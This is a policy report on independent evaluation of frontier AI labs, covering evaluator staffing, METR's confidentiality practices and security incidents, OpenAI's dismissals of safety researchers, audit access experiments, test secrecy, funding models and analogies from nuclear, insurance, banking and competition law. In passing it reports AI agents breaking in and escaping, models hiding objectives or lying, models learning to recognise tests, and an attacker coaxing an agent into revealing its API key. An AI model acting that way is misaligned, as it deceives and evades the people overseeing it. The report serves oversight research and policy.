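| Four months | 36 | 90 | 144 |
| One year | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Two years | 36 | 45 | 54 |

CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, including people who run the organisation or do research that doesn't involve embedding in labs. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, has roughly 30. Neither could staff most of the arrangements in the table without hiring many more people.

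Long stays need far fewer evaluators, and a team that never left its lab would need no cooling-off period. But evaluators who spend years with the same colleagues may become reluctant to embarrass them. Smaller teams would also reduce the number of evaluators needed. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Six teams of three would need 18 people with no cooling-off period, or 27 with one-year stays and a six-month cooling-off period. METR could provide 18, though it would have to give up much of its other work.

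### METR's confidentiality record

METR has more experience than most evaluators in keeping rivals' secrets separate. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know what it can do, when METR is testing it and which lab made it. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only they can see the model's answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's analysis code.

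Much of the policy deals with accidental hints. It warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since a listener can work out by elimination what it does have. Staff may say that METR found one lab's model more capable than another's on general autonomy tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no lab has a model close to doing some task, because that would reveal something about every lab METR has tested. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

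METR (2026) explains how the two security incidents it disclosed in August happened. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had largely left an AI to write, silently switched off the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR for public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing, and the key had no spending limit.

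In May, hackers who appeared to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. At the time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but it also included some outputs from sensitive ones. METR took the faulty service down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported it.

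METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. The May incident is the more worrying one for a lab, because METR's barriers between sensitive and ordinary data had failed before any hacker arrived. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and increased its monitoring. It also publicly disclosed mistakes that it could probably have kept quiet, although it first showed the account to some of the companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request.

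### The dismissals at OpenAI

A lab's staff can also pass secrets to an evaluator without the lab's approval. OpenAI says something like this happened before it dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

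Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

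OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, the Wall Street Journal reported, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had mishandled sensitive information. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

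Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to METR could still tell it something OpenAI had not cleared. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November terms for Apollo are clear but strict, limiting Apollo to approved employees.

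The dismissals could also distort comparisons between labs. According to CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If staff at one lab talk freely to a shared evaluator and staff at another are afraid to, the evaluator will probably hear about more problems at the first lab, even if that lab is safer.

### Technical ways to reveal less

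A lab can protect some secrets by not giving them to the evaluator. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it reached the model through an API, so the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) stayed with OpenAI. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI also gave it the raw chain of thought and answered written questions. Goyal and colleagues note that people can still use an API to infer how a model works, extract some of its training data or train an imitation on its answers. A lab can make this harder by limiting how many questions the evaluator can put to the model, but the evaluator will then miss more problems.

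A secure computing environment could protect both sides' secrets. The evaluator and the lab would use it roughly as follows:

1. They agree on a program that puts the evaluator's questions to the lab's model and scores the answers.
2. They load the program onto chips that keep their memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.
3. The chips issue a signed statement of exactly which program is running, and both sides check it.
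4. The lab sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The program releases only the scores.

A program that releases only scores works best when the evaluator knows in advance what to measure. METR and Redwood asked OpenAI for more transcripts after they noticed gaps in the data, and such a program would have hidden those gaps. The lab and the evaluator also have to trust the chips the program runs on, and researchers have broken into such hardware.

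Cryptography can also help with the worry that a lab might submit one model for testing and sell another. The lab computes a short fingerprint from the model's weights and gives it to the evaluator. Changing any weight would change the fingerprint, but the evaluator cannot recover the weights from it. The lab then supplies a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint produced a particular answer.

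For a large model, producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Rerunning a random sample of answers on a machine that both sides trust takes less. If a lab had used a different model for 1% of its answers, a check of 300 would catch at least one substitution about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided the check could reliably tell the two models apart. Either method could show that a test result came from the model customers use, but not that the model is safe. METR could not make that link for GPT-4 because it never had the released version.

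### How much access an audit needs

Labs and evaluators could settle some of their disputes if they knew which kinds of access improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues varied the level of access in experiments that used small neural networks as auditors. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores or word probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the model's internal layers one at a time, starting from the output. The researchers then looked for different combinations of access, questions and auditor size that gave equally good audits. Where they found them, an auditor could make up for less of one resource with more of another.

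A lab could refuse to show an auditor a model's internals and offer more questions instead if, for example, the auditor wanted to know whether the model treated two groups differently. That substitution would work badly for catching a developer who swapped in the model's response to a different question, because the auditor would need to see the internal layers, especially those nearest the input.

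Access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit in detecting lies. This is encouraging for labs that fear leaks, because showing an evaluator that layer's activity on chosen questions reveals much less than handing over the weights. Deeper access did not always help the auditors detect kinds of lies they had not been trained on, but using a larger auditor did. The auditors were also trained on labelled examples, which an evaluator looking for a new kind of misbehaviour would not have. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only API access missed.

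The experiments did not test the value of documents, logs or interviews, though the researchers say their method could extend to documents and logs. These three sources are much of what embedded evaluators seek, and also where they are most likely to learn a rival's secrets. So the paper may help a lab decide how much access to its model to give evaluators, but it does not show whether Apollo needs to speak to more of OpenAI's engineers.

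### Keeping the tests secret from the labs

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A lab that obtains the questions can train on them, and its model may then score well without having become safer or more capable. In a test of behaviour, the model might just learn to recognise the test. Questions can also end up in training data by accident.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, caused a dispute in January 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus demanded that OpenAI explain its business arrangement with Epoch and say how far it had trained, directly or indirectly, on the materials it had access to (quoted in Meyer, 2025). His complaint did not show that OpenAI had trained on them, but outsiders could not rule it out from the score, and a competitor had no reason to trust the result.

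Several safeguards that protect a lab's secrets expose the evaluator's own secrets. Questions sent through an API pass through the lab's servers, and though the lab can promise not to keep them, the evaluator usually can't check. An evaluator that uses the lab's laptop shows the lab its methods as well as its questions, and a lab employee sitting beside it can learn what it looks for. The secure environment described above avoids much of this problem because the lab never sees the questions.

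An evaluator can also hold some questions back. If Alder's model gets 90% on questions that Alder might have seen and 60% on equally difficult new ones, Alder has probably trained on the old ones. This works only while the new questions stay secret, so the evaluator has to keep writing more.

Leaked questions are a bigger problem for a common evaluator than for others, because it needs to give every lab the same questions to compare them fairly. If it tests one lab in January and another in June, the second has had five months to learn the questions from a leak, and the first may have trained its next model on them. Testing all the labs in the same week would solve this for one round. The next round would need new questions of equal difficulty, which the evaluator could check by running both sets on an older model that no lab was still training.

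## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

An evaluator can keep a lab's secrets and still write an unreliable report. If a lab picks its evaluator, pays it and decides whether to invite it back, the evaluator has a reason to go easy on the lab, even if the lab can't veto the report. This problem is more serious with a shared evaluator, because one compromised organisation could mislead the public about the whole industry.

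Suppose Alder, one of the two invented labs, pays an evaluator $2 million a year. It will certainly renew the contract after a mild report, but only half the time after a harsh one. A harsh report therefore costs the evaluator an expected $1 million next year, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. That is half the evaluator's annual income if Alder is its only client, but a twelfth if six labs each pay $2 million. A single lab would find it harder to put pressure on a common evaluator, but six labs that all thought it too strict could ruin it by leaving together.

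### How evaluators make a living

METR takes no payment for assessing AI risks, and it did not charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. It also tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. According to CNBC, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The commitments may be spread over several years, so the figures are not directly comparable, but METR can clearly afford to turn down a lab's fee.

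METR's rule on donations probably costs it a lot of money. Many people who worry about AI risk work at the labs, and Anthropic's listing has presumably made some of them rich. The rule's wording does not clearly exclude donations from a former employee who still owns shares.

AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives but accepts API credits, which pay for using a lab's models.

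OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, credits or both, though some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it does not stop OpenAI from hiring a different assessor next time.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. It justified this by citing the work's importance and urgency, and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. If Faculty wrote a damaging report, Accenture could lose that arrangement as well as the evaluation fee. But Accenture is a huge firm with many other clients, so it could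 survive the loss of Anthropic's business more easily than a small evaluator could.

Other evaluators have turned to investors. Vals AI, which had eight employees before it grew in 2026, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Investors can help an evaluator grow without donations, but they usually want a return, and the labs are the obvious customers for tests of whether models scheme.

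### Why access is harder to replace than money

Donors could pay for METR's computing if a lab stopped giving it free credits, but they could not buy it access to an unreleased model. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

A lab can use this dependence without dismissing the evaluator, by giving it less notice, a shorter test or a narrower question. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI may have had good practical reasons to start with a single training run, but METR could only accept the smaller study or go without one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told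 NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can criticize a lab without losing access. In May it criticized part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in October Anthropic gave it employee-level access. METR also described the Hugging Face break-in in August and signed a new agreement with OpenAI in November. But METR is the best-known evaluator, so a lab that dropped it would attract attention, while few people would notice if a lab stopped inviting a small biosecurity group.

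Some ties between evaluators and labs are personal. METR disclosed that it worked from a research centre that also hosted lab staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close relationships with employees of AI companies. It has since adopted a policy of weighing such conflicts against the skills a project needs. A strict ban would make evaluations difficult to staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, said that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

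### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year field experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

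1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements soon after the audit, without telling the auditor which ones. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

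Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that compares the fall with the usual spread between plants. The average improvement was modest, but it came mainly from the plants that had polluted most.

Gujarat's audits were compulsory under both systems, so the legal duty alone did not produce honest reports, which is a warning for American lawmakers. According to MINT Research, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would also have labs hire their own evaluators, but the Commerce Department could order a second assessment, somewhat like a back-check.

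### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI labs

A lab that chooses and pays its evaluator has the same conflict of interest, since it can favour a lenient one. A central fund would also be easy to copy. But the experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the back-checks.

Back-checks would work for some AI evaluations. A second team could run the same benchmark on the same saved version of a model, or use the same logs to recount the internal agents that Alder monitors. Other findings depend on judgement, such as METR's view that no major obstacle would slow Anthropic's research over the following year. Two honest teams could disagree about that, and paying evaluators to agree with the second team would encourage them to guess what it would conclude.

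Assigning evaluators at random would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and an established audit business. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and only a few organisations have ever worked inside a frontier lab. A random draw could send a virology group to read a model's chains of thought, so the organisers would need a separate list of evaluators for each subject. Frequent draws would also expose each lab's secrets to more people, a risk that hardly arises when an auditor measures a plant's emissions.

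The largest difference is that a plant could not lawfully refuse an audit, and the state could punish it for exceeding the limit. The threat of punishment probably explains much of the fall in pollution. An AI lab can still decline an assessment in most places, and there is no agreed limit for it to exceed. Changing who pays could make reports about labs more honest without making the labs safer.

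### What the evaluators' letter asked for

The contracts signed so far only partly meet the demands on control of findings, access and retaliation in the evaluators' public letter of September 2026. At the end of that month, Apollo Research separately argued that meaningful outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's. Less than two months later, it accepted much narrower terms from OpenAI, probably because it would otherwise have had no inside access.

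Evaluators have made their largest gains in control over their findings. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts for pre-release testing. The contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything from their work. They also treated the evaluator's own work, the answers of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as OpenAI's confidential information, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers how restricted it was.

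A model counted as unreleased if OpenAI had not released it by the date the evaluator wanted to publish. If an evaluator had found something so worrying that OpenAI shelved the model, the evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public why. The autumn 2026 terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are a large improvement, at least for conclusions if not for all the evidence behind them.

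METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the broad access that the letter asked for. OpenAI's do not, because it limits which staff and records its assessors can see. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the programme in a post quoted by NPR, saying that it gives "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Access to some tools and models, however deep, is still narrower than what the letter asked for.

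Neither company has announced much protection from retaliation. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but this protects Apollo only while the pilot lasts. OpenAI has not publicly promised to invite Apollo back if it dislikes the reports.

An earlier proposal, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith, unless there was evidence that they had broken the company's rules. This promise would help a researcher who tests a public chatbot, but not an embedded evaluator whose invitation expires.

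Alder could sign a two-year contract with an evaluator that allowed Alder to leave early only for specified reasons, such as a security breach, and let the evaluator publish Alder's explanation if Alder ended the contract early. Alder could choose someone else after two years, but it could not cut off an investigation just because the first report was embarrassing.

### Four ways to pay for a shared evaluator

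Private donors, a levy on the labs, random assignment and government could each reduce a different kind of influence that the labs have over a shared evaluator.

| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who could punish an unwelcome report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private donors | Each lab, by granting access | The lab, by ending access, or a major donor |
| Levy | All the labs, through a common fund | The fund's managers | The labs together, if payment is voluntary |
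| Random assignment | A fund or the lab, at a fixed fee | A draw from an approved list | Whoever controls the list |
| Government | Taxpayers, or labs through fees | A public agency | Elected politicians and their appointees |

#### Philanthropy

Labs already accept evaluators funded by donations. The labs get the credibility of an outside review without paying for it, and they can still decline the next one. Four competing labs accepted METR on this basis in the spring.

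The public can trust an evaluator funded by donors more than one paid by the lab, but it should still ask who the donors are. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe have more reason to fund this work than people who don't, and they may prefer evaluators who share their fears. A donor may also own part of a lab. METR's *Why donate?* says that METR relies on a wide range of independent donors, which reduces the power of any one of them. But donors cannot make a lab give evaluators access, and control over access is the labs' strongest form of influence.

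#### A levy on all labs

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also move evaluators between labs after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliated.

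If all six signatories of the Accord paid those amounts, the fund would collect between $60 million and $300 million. Each lab could easily afford its share, since $50 million is about 0.3% of Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and OpenAI already offers to pay its assessors. Labs would probably object more to letting the fund choose their evaluators than to the cost.

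Under the formula, a lab that rents its computers would pay less than one that builds its own data centres for the same amount of AI development, because renting involves less capital spending. A charge based on computing used for training would treat them more equally.

Whether the public should trust the fund depends on who appoints its managers. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading labs, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but labs would have a lot of influence over its early rules. The proposal gives industry and civil society representatives a say in running the fund. Labs could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund after its first harsh report, which a legal duty to pay would prevent.

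#### Random assignment from an approved list

Suppose an approved list has five evaluators, one of them lenient. A lab that can choose will pick the lenient one every year. If the evaluator is drawn at random each year, the lab has a 1 in 5 chance of getting the lenient one in any year and a 1 in 125 chance of getting it three years in a row. Evaluators would also have less reason to please a lab, because that could not win them its next contract.

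A lab would be reluctant to let someone else choose its evaluator because it might have to show its training records to a group it did not trust. It would probably ask for the right to reject at least one candidate. But if every lab rejected the same strict evaluator, that evaluator would get no work, and the others would notice that being strict had lost it business. The organisers could let labs reject an evaluator only for a specific reason, such as recent work for a competitor, and could publish each rejection.

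The public would have good reason to trust the draw as long as someone independent decided who was on the list and checked the results. But if each lab were assigned a different evaluator, there would be no common evaluator and the labs' reports would be harder to compare. A single draw each year could instead assign the same evaluator to every lab, so that no lab could choose a lenient one for itself. That evaluator would need enough staff to cover all the labs, which would leave very few candidates.

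#### Government

A government could pay for assessments and choose the evaluators, either its own institute or private groups it appoints. Labs have endorsed part of this idea. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he had told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that the company supported licensed evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI both backed California's two new laws on AI auditors. But labs would still hire the evaluators under those measures, which makes the measures easier for labs to support than an agency that sends its own evaluators.

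Freedman, whose group helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on evaluators, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might come to depend on labs' money and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would discourage this if officials were willing to revoke it, but it would not change who pays the evaluators. In Gujarat, the researchers also changed who paid.

A publicly funded evaluator could criticise a lab without losing income, but it could lose its budget or its director if it embarrassed the government. According to CNBC, President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", so the public might reasonably wonder whether his administration would appoint a strict evaluator or protect one. A legislature could reduce the risk of such political pressure by funding the evaluator through a fee fixed in law, giving its head a set term and requiring it to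 publish its findings.

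## How other industries came to share an inspector, and what competition law allows

Rivals in several older industries share an inspector. Most accepted it after an accident, or because an insurer or a government insisted. The nuclear industry is the closest parallel to what METR is attempting at the AI labs, because American utilities set up their own inspector, gave it wide access and kept most of its findings private.

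### How nuclear utilities came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utility executives later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by May many of them wanted a way to help one another focus on safety. A presidential commission on the accident recommended that the industry police its own standards, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

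An INPO inspection works roughly as follows:

1. INPO's own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spend about two weeks at the plant, watching people work and questioning them.
2. They compare what they find with INPO's objectives, which are more demanding than the legal minimum.
3. They write up each serious weakness as an area for improvement, and the utility commits to fixing it.
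4. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive.

In 1991 INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months. Two decades later it was inspecting them every 24 months, covering 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO collects performance data between visits, and a utility can compare its plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

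The utilities fund and oversee INPO, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an evaluator that depends on labs. Yet they also gave it ample authority to press individual members to change, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. They had good reason to, because one company's accident could ruin them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, every reactor owner has to contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

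INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. It relies partly on embarrassment, since chief executives learn one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting. Good ratings also save utilities money, because the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, receives INPO's reports and charges less for highly rated plants. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

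INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility that ran it resisted until the regulator acted. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then condemned the company's management in a letter to its leaders, and in early 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early.

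INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would make plant workers less candid and make utilities aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. NRC inspectors must read the reports, but they may not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

This secrecy has left the public with fewer safety notices. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had dropped a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC also cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. A shared private inspector can therefore weaken public oversight, even if neither it nor the regulator intends to.

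INPO has not prevented every serious failure either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

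INPO is having more trouble recruiting startups. Only one of the nine companies in a government pilot for advanced reactors has joined its programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to rules that might not suit small reactors. A young AI lab could object for the same reason to an evaluator built around Anthropic and OpenAI.

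### Insurers, shipowners, car buyers and banks

Fire insurers created the demand for what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1894 insurers in Chicago backed William Merrill, an engineer who tested electrical equipment for fire risk. Manufacturers paid for tests because insurers, and later city inspectors, were reluctant to accept equipment without UL's label. A company that refused testing could still sell its products, but to fewer customers. UL could keep designs confidential, since buyers only needed to know whether a product had passed. Today the federal workplace safety agency recognises several laboratories that compete with UL, so manufacturers that share standards can use different evaluators.

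In shipping, companies could switch to a more lenient inspector. London insurers and merchants started grading ships in 1760 to know what they were insuring. In 1799 shipowners who disliked the grades set up a rival register, and competition nearly bankrupted both before they merged in 1834. Their successors, called classification societies, certify that ships meet technical rules, and shipowners pay them. An owner facing an expensive repair could move to a society that might not insist on it. The tanker *Erika* had changed societies the year before it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999.

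When a ship changes societies, the leading societies now pass its records and a list of outstanding repairs to the new one. European port authorities publish how often they detain ships certified by each society. AI labs could copy both practices. Alder, one of the two invented labs, could still change evaluators, but the new evaluator would receive a list of everything Alder had not yet fixed.

Euro NCAP, which governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups launched in 1997, can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish a star rating without the carmaker's consent. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting adults, but a Volvo did within months. A crash test reveals very little about how a company designs its cars. Evaluators can similarly test a public chatbot without the lab's help, but they need the lab to give them access to the agents it uses internally.

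Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggests a stronger arrangement than Anthropic's. Federal examiners work continuously inside the largest American banks and can read almost any record. Both sides must keep the findings confidential, and a national bank that refused to let examiners in could lose its charter. Krell, the security executive who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, told Global Security Mag that whole teams examine large banks, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

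Banks have also looked for lenient examiners. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. Even when examiners have strong access, the problems they find may go unfixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings from its examiners when it failed in 2023.

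| Industry | Who created the inspector | Why companies accept it | Who sees the findings | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The utilities | Shared liability, insurance and peer pressure | Members, one insurer and, on site, the regulator | Costly or unavailable insurance, and pressure from peers |
| Electrical goods | Fire insurers | Buyers and inspectors want the label | The public sees only a pass | Lost sales |
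| Shipping | Insurers and merchants | Insurers and ports want a certificate | Mainly the owner and authorities | Trouble insuring or operating the ship |
| Cars | Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups | It can test without them | Everyone | A rating anyway |
| Banking | Congress | The law requires it | The bank and its regulators | Its charter |

### Which of these conditions the AI labs meet

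Like the utilities, AI labs can suffer for a competitor's failure, though to a lesser extent. The break-in by OpenAI's agents led to a lawsuit against its competitors too, but no law makes Anthropic pay if OpenAI's agents cause a disaster.

Most utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by teaching a neighbour to run its plant better. AI labs, by contrast, compete for the same customers. INPO survived after many plants began to sell power in competitive markets, which is mildly encouraging. However, those plants all sell the same electricity, whereas a lab wins customers by having a better model.

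In the nuclear, electrical and shipping industries, an insurer made it expensive to avoid inspection. AI insurers may be unable to do this for risks too large to cover. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to a lab without an evaluator, but some are part-owners of the labs. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27% and notes that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. The federal government may be the most plausible gatekeeper, since it could require an independent report on any model it buys.

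INPO shares its findings with the nuclear industry but not with the public. An AI evaluator would need almost the opposite arrangement, because the labs' critics want the findings made public and the labs want to keep their methods secret from one another. INPO can also borrow staff from other utilities, but OpenAI would not let Anthropic's engineers read its training records. The labs could more easily copy INPO's practice of warning every member about a serious event at one plant. A shared evaluator could tell every lab how OpenAI's agents escaped without revealing how OpenAI trained those agents.

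The government commission on the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and called one chapter of its report "Safety is not proprietary" (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling). In 2011 oil companies set up a safety centre inside their main trade association, which also lobbies for them, rather than creating an equivalent of INPO.

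The labs also lack a regulator as credible as the NRC was at Peach Bottom. In September senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. The government showed that it can act against a lab when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in June, but a single order is a poor substitute for inspections that labs expect every month.

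Two other differences limit the comparison with INPO. It has 27 members, so it could survive the loss of one, but if one or two of the leading labs left a common evaluator, it would no longer cover much of frontier AI development. Having few firms does make agreement easier. Nuclear plants also change slowly enough to be inspected every two years, while a lab may release several models in that time, so an AI evaluator would have to stay on site, as bank examiners do.

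### When competitors may choose an evaluator together

American competition law creates little difficulty if labs choose the same evaluator separately. If Alder and its rival Birch each decide alone to hire METR, they have made no agreement with each other. METR's spring pilot worked much like this. A joint choice carries more risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

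Courts find some agreements between competitors illegal, such as those to fix prices or cut output, without examining their effects. They usually judge joint safety standards under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Three Supreme Court cases show how a testing or standards body can violate competition law.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners complained that a trade association's laboratory had twice refused to give its product a seal of approval. It claimed that the tests were not objective, that its competitors in the association influenced them, and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court had heard no evidence yet, but it held that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott. Courts are now more willing to examine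 a boycott's effects before ruling it illegal.

The most serious allegation was the refusal to supply gas, because a seal that customers were free to ignore would have done the company much less harm. If labs and cloud companies agreed to deny computing power to any lab that failed a common evaluation, they would face a similar claim. Each cloud company would be safer deciding on its own. The labs therefore cannot simply organise the kind of gatekeeper that other industries had.

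In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable because two of its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved their scheme or gained from it. One of them served on a society committee while working as an executive at a dominant maker of boiler safety devices. He helped arrange an official letter implying that a competitor's new device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it to put off customers. If an evaluator let lab employees help write its findings, it could be liable for what they did in its name, and a small nonprofit might not survive the damages.

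In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the largest US maker of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire safety code. The company and its allies packed a standards association's meeting with about 230 recruits, and the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. The company argued that it was effectively lobbying the many governments that adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition. The Court accepted that private standards can help competition when experts decide on the merits and the rules stop interested companies from biasing the result.

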